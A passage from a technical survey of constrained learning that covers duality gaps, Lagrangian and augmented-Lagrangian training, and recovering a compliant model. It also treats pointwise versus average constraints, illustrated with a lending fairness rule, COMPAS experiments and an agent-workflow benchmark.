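The second comes from having to use a model the network can represent. Take the best function in the enlarged class when every limit is tightened by Mν. Some model in the actual class is within ν of this function, so each of the model's losses differs from the function's by at most Mν. The model therefore meets the original limits, and its prediction loss is at most Mν higher than the function's. Tightening the limits also raises the best achievable prediction loss by at most Mν times Δ, the sum of the multipliers, because each multiplier is the rate at which that loss rises as its limit is tightened. The two increases add up to at most (1 + Δ)Mν.

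The third source of error is sampling. Each loss in the Lagrangian may be off by up to ζ, and the multipliers scale the errors in the requirement losses, so the total is at most (1 + Δ)ζ. Unlike the second error, this one shrinks as the lender collects more data.

The size of Δ depends on the margin by which a model can meet all the constraints. At a model that meets each one with margin ξ, the Lagrangian is at most the prediction loss minus ξ times the sum of the multipliers. If that sum were above B/ξ, the dual function would be lower than it is with all multipliers at zero, so the multipliers could not be optimal. Δ is therefore at most B/ξ.

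With B = M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ζ = 0.02, the bound works out as follows.

| Margin ξ | Largest possible Δ | Error from the class of models | Error from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 1.53 |

Losses here are between 0 and 1, so an error bound of 0.33 is weak and a bound of 1.53 guarantees nothing. The true multipliers may be far smaller than B/ξ. If they total 1, the error is at most 0.06 whatever the margin. But the lender can observe only the multipliers on the sample, and Chamon and Ribeiro concede that classical estimates of the others are often too loose to be informative.

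The theorem doesn't apply to the lender's own rule at these values. A flip rate can't be negative, so a 1% limit leaves a margin of at most 0.01. The theorem assumes strict feasibility, which requires a margin of more than Mν, or 0.01 here.

Counts have a further problem, because a class that generalises cannot also come close to every splice. Splicing "accept everyone" with "reject everyone" gives classifiers that accept the applicants in one region and reject the rest. If the distribution has no atoms, there are infinitely many regions that each contain half of the applicants, with any two sharing a quarter of the applicants, so any two of the corresponding classifiers disagree on half of all applicants. If the class had a model within ν of each classifier, any two of those models would differ by at least 1/2 − 2ν. A class with a finite VC dimension cannot contain infinitely many models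 that are all at least some fixed positive distance apart, so ν must be at least 1/4. With M = 1, the theorem then applies only to limits above 25%. The value of 0.01 in the table is therefore realistic only when the losses are convex in the output.

The gap may still be small for real networks. The argument for the second error used an approximation to just one function, the solution of the tightened problem, which may well be simple enough for a network to represent closely. The theorem requires a good approximation to every function in the enlarged class because nobody knows in advance which one will matter. In practice, the gap is small if the network can represent something close to the best unrestricted solution. That is plausible for a large network, but it is a judgement about the task and the network that the lender can't verify by computing the bound.

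### What a small gap implies for fixed weights

Suppose the gap is a small number g, and let λ\* be the best multipliers. At λ\*, the Lagrangian of the constrained solution is at most P\*, and the minimum of the Lagrangian over all models is P\* − g. The constrained solution therefore comes within g of minimising a penalised objective with weights fixed at λ\*.

When the duality gap is small enough for the standard dual method to work, there is also a fixed penalty weight that nearly attains the constrained value. This undercuts one of the main objections to penalties, raised by Chamon and colleagues in their first paper on the duality gap, that there may be no weights for which the penalised solution is feasible. In the cosine example, the only feasible solution that any weight gives has the worst prediction loss, but the gap there is large, so the standard dual method fails too. For rich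 models, a defender of constrained learning therefore can't rely on both a small gap and the absence of a suitable weight.

The remaining complaint is that it is hard to find the weight and then get the right model from it. With the lender's two models, the first minimises the penalised objective at any weight below 0.909 and the second does at any weight above it. A weight of 0.90 gives a flip rate of 3% and 0.92 gives 0.8%, so overshooting slightly is enough. Overshooting does not help in the earlier example with objective 3 − x, where the gap is zero but every x ties at the matching weight. The dual algorithm has the same difficulty because its last step is also a penalised training run. Rahimi and colleagues explain that the dual solution determines only an average of the minimisers' excesses, so obtaining one compliant model takes a separate argument.

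Dual ascent has a clear advantage for finding weights when there are several requirements, because each trained model shows how to adjust all the multipliers. The advantage is smaller with a single requirement, because bisection also uses the sign of the excess to decide whether to raise or lower the weight, and Ramirez and colleagues needed only seven runs with it.

The guaranteed version of the algorithm can take far longer than that. For one constraint with B = 1, Chamon and colleagues require a step size η of at most 2ζ, and a number of rounds equal to the square of the best multiplier divided by 2ηMν, plus one. If ζ = 0.02, Mν = 0.01 and the best multiplier is 5, the largest allowed step size is 0.04, and the algorithm needs 31,251 rounds, each a complete training run. These are worst-case figures, and Chamon and colleagues say people usually choose the settings by trial and error.

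In their experiments they update the multipliers once per pass through the data, without waiting for training to finish. They report good results, but acknowledge that their convergence guarantee no longer applies. Ramirez and colleagues also adjusted the multiplier during a single run, which is why their constrained method was so much faster than a search over weights. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the fast version of the algorithm.

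Chamon and colleagues acknowledge in the first paper that the choice between limits and weights matters less if the designer picks both by testing on held-out data. They still prefer limits in that case because limits are easier to interpret, a reason that does not depend on duality.

### Large enough for duality, small enough to learn

Rahimi and colleagues describe the fixed error ν as the result of two conflicting requirements on the class of models. For the gap to vanish with non-convex losses, the class should contain every splice of its members, which makes it enormous. Splicing just "accept everyone" and "reject everyone" over all possible regions produces every possible classifier, including ones that memorise the sample and fail on everyone else. But for results on a sample to carry over to new applicants, the class has to be small enough to exclude most of these classifiers.

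The order of the steps in Chamon and colleagues' proof reflects the same conflict. They establish duality over the enlarged class, then restrict it to models that a network can represent, and finally replace expectations with sample averages. They can't restrict the class first because they would lose the guarantee of a zero duality gap. Introducing the sample first would require the enlarged class to generalise, which it usually doesn't. Because a single class of networks has to serve for both duality and generalisation, some error remains however much data is used.

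Rahimi and colleagues avoid this by using different classes for the two purposes. They state the population problem over a space of kernel models. With the commonly used Gaussian kernel, such a model is a weighted sum of smooth bumps, each centred on some input, or a limit of such sums. The space is not closed under splicing, because a smooth function can't jump at the boundary of a region. But such a function can change steeply within a thin strip along the boundary. If the strip contains few applicants, the smooth version has almost the same losses as the splice.

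Kernel models can in this way approximate any function in a much larger, spliceable space as closely as desired. The lowest value of the Lagrangian is therefore the same over both spaces at every multiplier. The best constrained value is also the same, so the duality gap, which is zero in the larger space, is zero for kernel models too. This result, like that of Chamon and colleagues, assumes that the inputs have no atoms and that some model is strictly feasible.

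When training on a sample of n applicants, they search only among kernel models whose norm, a measure of complexity that is large for functions with sharp changes, is at most Qₙ. The sampling error is then proportional to Qₙ/√n, apart from a smaller term, so the limit can grow with the sample as long as it grows more slowly than √n. Their standard choice is the fourth root of n. Increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100 million applicants then raises the limit from 10 to 100 and lowers the ratio from 0.1 to 0.01.

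The growing norm limit Qₙ replaces the fixed error ν. For any tolerance ε, some finite norm is large enough to bring the Lagrangian within ε of its minimum at every relevant multiplier. Once Qₙ passes that norm, restricting the search adds an error of at most ε. Both errors shrink towards zero, so the dual value on the sample converges to P\* exactly.

Convergence is slow, however. If kernel models of moderate norm approach the best function quickly enough, the number of applicants needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary learning in a class of fixed complexity. The number grows faster in harder cases.

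The result also covers only kernel models and assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of the Lagrangian. For a kernel model, this means choosing one coefficient per data point, which is still a non-convex problem if the losses are non-convex. For a neural network of fixed size, the best available guarantee still includes an error that depends on how well the network approximates the solution. Without further assumptions, Rahimi and colleagues prove a result only about the optimal value. Their guarantee for the model that the learner returns requires an additional condition, and even then the model may exceed its limits by an amount that more data does not remove.

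## From multipliers to one model that meets the requirement

A lender that has found the best multipliers still has to get a model from them. Training once more with those multipliers as fixed weights may return a model that does not come close to meeting every limit. This is because Chamon and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that at least one of the models minimising the Lagrangian nearly meets every limit, and other models may reach the same minimum. Optimisation researchers call this problem primal recovery, because they call the model's parameters the primal variables and the multipliers the dual variables.

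### Compliance on average

In the cosine example, where the prediction loss is cos x and sin x may not exceed 0.5, x = 0 and x = π/2 both minimise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, 1. An even mixture of the two meets the limit on average, but x = π/2 alone gives twice the limit, and x = 0 meets the limit with the worst possible prediction loss. The solution is x = π/6.

Dual ascent never settles on this problem. With a step size of 0.3, the multiplier climbs from 0 to 1.05 in seven rounds while training keeps returning π/2. Training then returns 0, the multiplier drops to 0.90, training returns π/2 again, and the two solutions alternate forever. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the model still jumps between 0 and π/2.

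The lender's two candidates behave the same way. The accurate model has 10% errors and a 3% flip rate, and the compliant model has 12% errors and a 0.8% flip rate. Near the best multiplier, the multiplier rises ten times as much after a round that returns the accurate model as it falls after a round that returns the compliant model. Training therefore returns the accurate model in about one round in 11, which is also its share of the best mixture.

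It is easy to see why the rounds comply on average. Each update adds η times the excess to the multiplier, and resetting a negative multiplier to zero can only raise it. If the multiplier starts at zero, then after T rounds

$$\text{average excess}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}.$$

Strict feasibility keeps the multiplier bounded, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the cosine run, the right-hand side is 0.003 after 1,000 rounds, although every second model is at twice the limit.

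*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) shows this happening in a real training run with several fairness constraints. After the accuracy had settled, the model violated each constraint but one in 30% to 45% of iterations, and it violated at least one constraint in 85% of them. Stopping training at an arbitrary point would probably have produced a model that violated a constraint.

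Averaging the parameters from all the rounds solves this in a convex problem, but it may not in a non-convex one. For example, the average of 0 and π/2 is π/4, where the requirement loss is 0.71.

### Drawing a model at random

If the models from the different rounds meet the requirement on average, the lender can keep them all and draw one at random for each applicant. Elenter and colleagues list several guarantees for non-convex problems that rely on this randomisation, including those in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* by Agarwal and colleagues (2018) and *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* by Cotter and colleagues (2019). The approach doesn't require convexity in the parameters, but the training runs must get close to the minimum.

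Elenter and colleagues object that the lender would have to store a growing collection of models, and that random choice makes decisions harder to explain. The lender does not have to keep every model, however. Once it has measured every model's losses, it can find the best probabilities by solving a linear programme. A linear programme of this form always has a solution that uses at most one more model than there are requirements, so four models are enough for three requirements.

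The randomness is harder to justify. Two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, and a rejected applicant might succeed by applying again. The average flip rate of 1% holds only if the same draw is used for both versions of an applicant. If someone reapplied with a different recorded gender and got a fresh draw, the decision could change just because a different model was drawn.

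The lender could instead test the model from every round and keep the most accurate one that passes. This gives the best single answer in the two-model example, the compliant model, but the worst feasible answer in the cosine example, x = 0. The rounds are not guaranteed to produce a good compliant model. The lender would also need fresh data for a final check, since a model chosen from many using one sample may have passed by luck.

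### Why rich models can make ties harmless

Elenter and colleagues look for conditions under which every minimiser at the best multipliers is nearly compliant, so that it doesn't matter which one training returns. They first replace the network with a convex set of functions. Every loss must be convex in the model's output, and the prediction loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with some curvature μ. Two different functions then cannot both be minimisers, because averaging their outputs would give a lower value than either. The single minimiser at the best multipliers is the constrained solution, φ\*.

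A network can only approximate φ\*. Suppose that for every function in the set some network is within ν of it, that the losses change by at most M times the change in output, and that the network's best multipliers add up to Λ. At those multipliers, the network that minimises the Lagrangian is at most Mν(1 + Λ) above the lowest value any function in the set reaches. By strong convexity, this network is within √(2Mν(1 + Λ)/μ) of the function that reaches the lowest value. Each of its requirement losses therefore differs from that function's by at most M times that distance.

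There is one more source of error, because the best multipliers for networks are not quite the best multipliers for the larger set of functions. Including it, their theorem bounds the difference between the requirement losses of the trained network f and those of φ\*:

$$\max_i\,\big|R_i(f)-R_i(\varphi^\star)\big|\;\le\;M\,\big[1+\kappa(1+\Delta)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2\,m\,M\,\nu\,(1+\Lambda)}{\mu}}.$$

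Here m is the number of requirements and Δ is the larger of the two sums of multipliers. The condition number κ is at least 1 and is large when the losses curve much more in some directions than in others or when two requirements nearly duplicate each other. Since φ\* meets every requirement, the bound also limits how far the network can exceed any level.

Richer models and less demanding requirements both tighten the bound, but ν is under a square root, so the approximation must be four times as good to halve the bound. With one requirement and M, μ, κ, Λ and Δ all equal to 1, the bound is 0.6 for ν = 0.01 and 0.06 for ν = 0.0001. A bound of one percentage point would require ν to be about 0.000003. No one can verify that for a real network, so the theorem explains why larger models might help, but it doesn't give the lender a usable number.

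The assumptions also exclude flip rates and error rates, which are not convex in the output, and the theorem doesn't account for sampling error. When Elenter and colleagues apply the theorem to the training procedure, the guarantee covers the model from the round with the highest dual value so far, which may not be the last round.

Their experiment used COMPAS, a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica compiled to study predictions of reoffending. They trained a two-layer network with 64 hidden units and limited how much its predicted probabilities could change when a person's gender or race changed. The last model still did about as well as a random draw over late rounds, with similar accuracy and similar sensitivity to these attributes. When they gave the network more of the input's dimensions, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten. This is consistent with constraints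 failing in 85% of iterations, because the theorem limits the size of violations and not their frequency.

### Adding curvature

The augmented Lagrangian method changes the function that training minimises, so that the constrained solution becomes a minimum. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell proposed it separately in 1969. Write g for the excess R(θ) − c. For one requirement, the augmented Lagrangian is the prediction loss plus

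$$\begin{cases}\lambda g+\dfrac{q}{2}\,g^2 & \text{if }\lambda+qg\ge 0,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda^2}{2q} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where q > 0 is a penalty coefficient. The lower line stops the squared term from punishing a model for being well inside the limit. A gradient step on this function is the same as a step on an ordinary penalised loss with weight max{0, λ + qg}. The weight therefore responds at once to the current violation, as well as through the slower changes in λ.

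A squared penalty alone leaves a small violation at every finite weight q, because its slope is zero at the limit and cannot balance the slope of the prediction loss there. A multiplier λ supplies that slope, so the squared term only has to supply curvature, and a moderate q can give the exact solution.

In the earlier example, with objective 3 − x and limit x ≤ 1, every x from 0 to 3 minimises the Lagrangian when the multiplier is 1. With the same multiplier, the augmented Lagrangian near x = 1 is 2 + (q/2)(x − 1)², and for any positive q its only minimum is at x = 1.

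In the cosine example, the right multiplier, 0.577, is not enough on its own, because the ordinary Lagrangian curves downwards at the solution, π/6, where its second derivative is −1.155. The squared term adds 0.75q to that second derivative, which is q times the square of the requirement loss's slope.

| q | Second derivative at π/6 | Value at 0 | Value at π/6 | Value at π/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
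| 0 | −1.15 | 0.711 | 0.866 | 0.289 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.944 | 0.866 | 0.664 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.914 |

Once q is above about 1.54, the solution is a local minimum, and gradient descent that starts close enough will stay there. But π/2 has a lower value until q reaches about 4.62, so for q between these values, a search for the global minimum would still return a model at twice the limit.

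With many parameters, the squared term adds curvature only in directions that change the requirement loss. In the remaining directions, the ordinary Lagrangian must already curve upwards, which is called the second-order sufficient condition. This condition holds automatically in the cosine example because there are no remaining directions. It is far less certain for a large network, which often has directions in parameter space along which none of the losses change.

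### Exact learnability and its conditions

*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) applies this method to constrained learning. In the standard theory, the fixed error ε₀ comes from the duality gap of the network class, which Chamon and colleagues could bound only by comparing the class with a much larger one. The augmented Lagrangian closes this gap within the network class itself. This requires continuous losses and some technical conditions on the set of nearly feasible models, but not convexity or a rich class.

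For finite optimal multipliers to exist, Boero and colleagues add three conditions. The losses must be twice differentiable in the parameters, the gradients of the constraints that are exactly at their limits must be linearly independent at the solution, and the second-order condition must hold there. Similar conditions must hold for the problem on the sample. With high probability, the solution of the sample problem then exceeds no limit by more than the sampling error ζ, and its prediction loss is within

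$$(2+\Delta)\,\zeta+\frac{q}{2}\,m\,\zeta^2$$

of the best feasible value. In this bound, Δ is the larger of the sums of optimal multipliers on the population and on the sample, and q is the larger of the two penalty coefficients. No term for approximation error remains, so they conclude that constrained problems are PACC learnable and not merely near-PACC learnable.

The bound shrinks to zero with more data only if the sample's multipliers and penalty coefficient stay bounded. In the earlier two-model counterexample, model A is better than model B by 1/16, but on the sample it breaks a limit by |τ̄|, a sampling error that shrinks as the sample grows. For B, the solution on the sample, to minimise the augmented Lagrangian, λ|τ̄| + (q/2)τ̄² must be at least 1/16. So λ or q has to grow as τ̄ shrinks, and the bound never falls below 1/16. The conditions at the solution exclude this example,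 but checking them on a real problem requires already knowing the solution. They also exclude flip rates, which are not continuous, and networks built from ReLU units, which have kinks.

PACC learning was already possible in principle by loosening the constraints on the sample, if someone could solve the resulting constrained problem. Boero and colleagues add a way to approach that problem through a series of unconstrained training runs, and explain why the resulting models should comply without any averaging. Suppose a coefficient q already closes the duality gap. If the lender raises it to q + δ, the training objective rises by at least δg²/2 for any model that exceeds a limit by g, and stays the same for a model exactly at the limit. A violating model can therefore no longer tie for the minimum. In the cosine example, π/2 and π/6 give the same value at q = 4.62, and π/2 gives a higher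 value at any larger q. As the multipliers converge, the violations shrink to zero, provided each training run gets close enough to the global minimum.

They tested the method on COMPAS with the same kind of fairness constraints that Elenter and colleagues used. The multipliers moved more smoothly than with the ordinary Lagrangian, and the last model was slightly more accurate and satisfied the constraints better. They report that the share of predictions that change when gender is flipped fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. They don't name the baseline for the 7.6%, but it's probably the ordinary Lagrangian's last model rather than unconstrained training, because the figure comes directly after a comparison with that model. Choosing at random among the ordinary method's models worked about as well as using the augmented method's single model. Both methods used the same settings, including the step size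 for the multipliers, so the ordinary method might have done better with settings chosen for it.

### Damping the multipliers

Many practitioners keep the ordinary Lagrangian and change how they update the multiplier. They use

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta\,g_t+\omega\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\},$$

where g_t is the current excess, g_{t−1} is the previous one and ω is a damping coefficient. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control, because the multiplier depends on the current error as well as on the accumulated errors. Suppose η is 0.1, ω is 2, and the excess has just fallen from 0.30 to 0.20. The plain rule would raise the multiplier by 0.02. The damped rule lowers it by 0.18, which eases off before the model overshoots. People have used such updates in reinforcement learning and classification, and for language models too.

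Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* that damping and augmentation are nearly the same. If the multiplier never reaches zero, the damping terms from successive steps cancel except for the first and last. The multiplier then equals a starting value, plus η times the sum of past excesses, plus ω times the current excess. The augmented Lagrangian's effective weight, λ + qg, has the same form with q = ω.

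For equality constraints, which require R(θ) to equal c, the two methods produce identical models at every step if their starting values match. This is also true with Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks. For inequality constraints, the methods reset negative weights at different points, so their paths can differ. They still have the same stable resting points, except when a constraint is exactly at its limit but its multiplier is zero.

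Under conditions like those of Boero and colleagues, every local solution of the constrained problem, meaning a feasible model that no nearby feasible model beats, becomes a stable resting point of the method once ω is large enough and the step sizes are small enough. The method has no other stable resting points. A run that converges has therefore met the requirement on the data it used, though a much better model may exist elsewhere.

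This explains why damping worked for Ramirez and colleagues in the cosine example. They started every run at x = 0.5 and used a damping coefficient equivalent to q = 12, well above the 1.54 needed to make the solution a local minimum.

The equivalence holds only if the multiplier changes after every gradient step. If training takes several steps between updates, all but the first minimise the ordinary Lagrangian with a frozen weight, and in the cosine example that pushes x towards an end. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in that case. Chamon and colleagues' guarantee instead requires a nearly complete training run between updates. Damping therefore gives some theoretical support to the fast version of the algorithm, which their guarantee did not cover. The support is weaker, though, because convergence is certain only from a starting point close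 enough to a solution, and the analysis treats the losses as known functions instead of noisy estimates from small batches.

The user also has to choose ω. A larger value makes more solutions reachable and reduces oscillation, but too large a value makes the problem badly conditioned and slows training. The smallest value that works depends on the curvature at the solution, which isn't known in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest using existing augmented Lagrangian schedules that raise the coefficient when violations aren't shrinking fast enough.

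### When the multipliers are enough

Rahimi and colleagues have three objections to augmentation. First, the penalty coefficient needs tuning and can make the problem ill-conditioned, as Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien confirm. Second, the second-order conditions are more restrictive than the no-atoms assumption that splicing relies on. Third, the guarantees still depend on the distribution. For the kernel models they study, the ordinary Lagrangian already has no duality gap, so they see no need to augment it.

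A zero duality gap doesn't produce a compliant model by itself, so they study how much can be inferred about such a model from the multipliers. At the best multipliers, each slope of the dual function is an average of the excesses of tied minimisers, or a limit of such averages. One of these slopes has no positive entries, and a minimiser whose excesses matched it would comply. Their closure-realization gap measures how far the minimisers can be from matching the slopes. For each slope, they take the minimiser whose excesses are closest to it and find the largest difference over the requirements. The gap is the worst such difference over all slopes.

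The same calculation works for the toy problems, although the formal definition is for kernel models:

| Problem | Excesses of the tied minimisers | Possible slopes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lender's two models, in percentage points | −0.2 and 2 | −0.2 to 2 | 1.1 |
| Objective 3 − x, limit x ≤ 1 | everything from −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 | 0 |

In the last row the gap is zero even though many of the tied models break the limit. A zero gap means that a suitable minimiser exists, or at least that some come as close as desired, but the learner still has to find it. Rahimi and colleagues' learning rule does this by choosing the tied model whose excesses are closest to a slope with no positive entries. Ordinary training does not make this choice. The gap can also be pessimistic, as in the lender's row, where the relevant slope is zero and the model whose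 excesses are closest to it is the compliant one.

If the dual function has no kink at the best multipliers, it has only one slope there, so every minimiser has the same excesses and any of them meets the requirement. This happens, for example, when almost every input has a single best output at those multipliers. Strong convexity gives the same result in the function space that Elenter and colleagues start from.

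The main theorem for kernel models limits the eventual violation to the size of the gap. The prediction loss can exceed the best feasible value by up to 4M/ξ times the gap, where M now bounds the size of the losses and ξ is the margin by which some model meets every requirement. With M = 1 and a margin of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 allows an extra prediction loss of up to 0.4. The theorem also assumes that minimisers on the sample approach minimisers on the population, and Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that this is the assumption readers have most reason to question. They offer a general test for it, but the test works only when there are no ties, and the gap is already zero in that case.

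Rahimi and colleagues construct one problem with a positive gap that satisfies all their assumptions. Two constant predictors tie, one of them 0.25 above the limit and the other 0.25 below it. A predictor that used one constant for some inputs and the other for the rest could meet the limit exactly, but a kernel model is smooth and can't jump between them. Both constants are equally far from the target slope, so the learning rule may return the one that violates the limit, however much data is available. Increasing the models' complexity faster as the sample grows would allow sharper transitions and reduce the violation, but Rahimi and colleagues don't work out how fast it would have to increase. They also leave open how to recognise such problems in general, having checked only this one by hand.

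## Requirements on average, on most cases and on every case

The guarantees so far mostly concern averages over everyone a model affects, and an average can be low even when the model seriously harms a few people. A designer can instead limit how many people suffer more than a set amount of harm, or limit the harm to each person. These requirements need different training methods and different amounts of data to check.

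### Three kinds of limit

Suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how much harm a model does to each user, and let ℓ(f, z) be the harm that model f does in case z. The designer can choose between three kinds of constraint:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{average:}&\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(f,z)]\le c\\ \text{chance:}&\quad \Pr[\ell(f,z)>\tau]\le\alpha\\ \text{pointwise:}&\quad \ell(f,z)\le c\ \text{ for almost every } z\end{aligned}$$

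"Almost every" allows exceptions only among cases whose total probability is zero. The three models below all have a mean harm of 0.01.

| Model | Mean harm | Users with harm above 0.1 | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user suffers 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.01 |
| 5% of users suffer 0.2, the rest nothing | 0.01 | 5% | 0.2 |
| 1% of users suffer 1, the rest nothing | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |

All three models meet an average limit of 0.01, including the last, which does the greatest possible harm to one user in 100. A chance constraint that lets 1% of users suffer harm above 0.1 rules out the middle model but allows the last. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) objects to chance constraints because they count a violation the same however large it is. A pointwise cap of 0.2 rules out the last model and allows the other two.

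A limit on average harm somewhat restricts the number of badly harmed users. If harm can't be negative, the share of users who suffer more than τ is at most the mean divided by τ, so a mean of 0.01 allows at most 10% of users to suffer more than 0.1. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that any share below that maximum can occur. To reduce the maximum share suffering more than 0.1 to 1% through the average alone, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.001, which would also rule out a model that does a trivial 0.01 of harm to every user.

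Several average constraints together can be weaker still. Suppose half of users get safe but useless answers, and the other half get useful but unsafe ones. This meets a 50% limit on useless answers and a 50% limit on unsafe ones, but nobody gets an answer that is both safe and useful. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues give this kind of failure as a reason for pointwise constraints.

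The average of a yes-or-no loss is the violation rate. The lender's 1% rule is therefore a chance constraint, and the earlier results on average constraints cover it. The pointwise version of the rule would forbid any decision from changing with recorded gender, and a model can satisfy this by ignoring that field.

A pointwise limit on prediction error is harder to meet, because two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay. Cross-entropy, a common loss, is −log of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If both outcomes are possible for a record, a cap of 1.5 on every case limits the model's confidence, because the model must give each outcome a probability of at least e^(−1.5), or 22%. No model can meet a cap below 0.69 for such records, because it can't give both outcomes more than 50%.

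### One multiplier for every case

An average constraint has a single multiplier. A pointwise constraint has a multiplier λ(z) for every possible case, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f,z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(z)\,(\ell(f,z)-c)\big],$$

where ℓ₀ is the prediction loss. On a sample, each training case gets its own multiplier, which follows the same update rule as before but responds only to that case's excess. Training then concentrates on the hard cases, as if they occurred more often in the data. A case with a multiplier of 3 counts three times as much in the constraint term as one with a multiplier of 1, and a case that easily meets the limit doesn't count at all.

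The best multipliers depend on both how rare and how hard a case is. Suppose that loosening the limit by 0.1 for one group of applicants would lower the best achievable prediction loss by about 0.02, a sensitivity of 0.2. Boero and colleagues show that the multiplier is this sensitivity divided by the probability of drawing such a case. If the group makes up 20% of applicants, its average multiplier is 1. If it makes up 0.2%, the average multiplier is 100, and the lender may have too few examples of a group that strongly affects the solution.

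Pointwise constraints avoid the problem in the earlier two-model counterexample, where sampling noise excluded the best model under an average constraint. A model that meets a limit with probability 1 also meets it on every case in the sample, so the learning rule never excludes it. Boero and colleagues use this to prove that the sample solution's prediction loss is at most 2ζ₀ above the best feasible value, where ζ₀ is the sampling error in the prediction loss. The solution also meets the limit on all but a small share of new cases, and that share shrinks as the sample grows. In their definition of PACC learning, Chamon and Ribeiro likewise count a pointwise constraint as met if it holds on all but a fraction ε of cases.

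However, the sample solution can have a prediction loss far below the best feasible value, because the sample imposes no limit on cases outside it. Boero and colleagues give an example in which x is a random number between 0 and 1. The task is to choose θ to minimise (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x. If x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the solution is θ = 0 and the best value is 1. On a sample, the solution is the smallest x drawn, so the error depends on how close that x is to 0.

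The table compares a uniform distribution with one in which small values are very rare and the probability of a draw below x is e^(1−1/x). The typical smallest of N draws is the value that a single draw has a 1/N chance of falling below.

| Sample size N | Smallest draw, uniform | Error in the best value | Smallest draw, rare small values | Error in the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.126 | 0.24 |
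| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.067 | 0.13 |

When small values are rare, a thousand times as much data reduces the error by less than half, and other distributions are worse. No single sample size is enough for all distributions. Uniform convergence still holds, because the objective doesn't involve x and the sample average of θ − x has the same error for every θ, which shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√N.

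The example is less alarming for someone who mainly cares about the requirement, because under either distribution the sample solution breaks the limit for only about one new case in N. Finding out how much full compliance would worsen the objective is slow. That matters for the two-sided definition of PACC learning that Boero and colleagues use, but the sample solution would satisfy a one-sided definition.

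In the example, all the weight falls on the single point x = 0, which has no probability of turning up in a sample, so its multiplier would have to be infinite. Boero and colleagues prove that bounded multipliers are enough to prevent such failures. If no optimal multiplier exceeds γ, the dual value on the sample is, with high probability, within

$$2\zeta_0+\gamma\,\zeta$$

of the true one, where ζ is the sampling error in the requirement loss. With both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.07 for γ = 5 and 1.02 for γ = 100. For a neural network, the guarantee on the prediction loss also includes a fixed approximation error, as it did for average constraints. The network now has to approximate the required functions closely on almost every input where the constraint applies, and not just on average.

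### Clipping the multipliers

Since nobody knows the optimal multipliers in advance, Boero and colleagues propose to cap them at γ during training. They prove that this amounts to solving the dual of a relaxed problem, in which each case may exceed its limit by an amount u(z) at a price of γ per unit:

$$\min_{f,\;u\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f,z)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(z)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(f,z)\le c+u(z)\ \text{ for almost every } z.$$

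Each unit of slack on case z adds γ to the Lagrangian of this problem and subtracts λ(z). The Lagrangian is minimised over the slack, and slack increases it while λ(z) is below γ, so only cases whose multipliers reach γ get any. Ideally these cases will be few, perhaps outliers or mislabelled records that would otherwise distort the model.

The share of cases that break the limit depends on the cap γ. In the example with uniform x, minimising (θ − 1)² plus γ times the average excess gives θ = 2/(2 + γ). This solution breaks the limit in half of all cases when the cap is 2, in 10% when it is 18, and in 1% when it is 198. A low cap makes the sample more representative of the problem being solved, but that problem may impose a much weaker requirement than the one the designer started with.

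The cheapest slack for a case is exactly its excess over the limit. Substituting this into the relaxed problem turns it into

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_0(f,z)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;\ell(f,z)-c)\big],$$

which is the excess penalty from earlier, with a fixed weight γ and applied case by case. If there is no duality gap, clipped constrained training and this fixed penalty have the same optimal value, and a designer could train with the penalty directly. Support vector machines have long used the same device. Hounie and colleagues point out that the original version required every training point to be on the correct side of the boundary by a margin, while the later "soft-margin" version lets points fall short at a fixed price.

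### Predicting which coding workflows succeed

Boero and colleagues tested pointwise training on a task from FLORA-Bench, a benchmark about teams of language-model agents. A network predicts whether a workflow (the agents' instructions and the order in which they work) will solve a coding problem. The problems come from two collections, and the training set has far fewer from HumanEval than from MBPP. Ordinary training minimised the average cross-entropy and did worse on HumanEval. Pointwise training also capped the cross-entropy of every case, and a clipped version kept the multipliers at or below 1.

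The HumanEval problems got larger multipliers, as the theory predicts for rare cases. Compared with ordinary training, the clipped version changed the test results as follows.

| Problems | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

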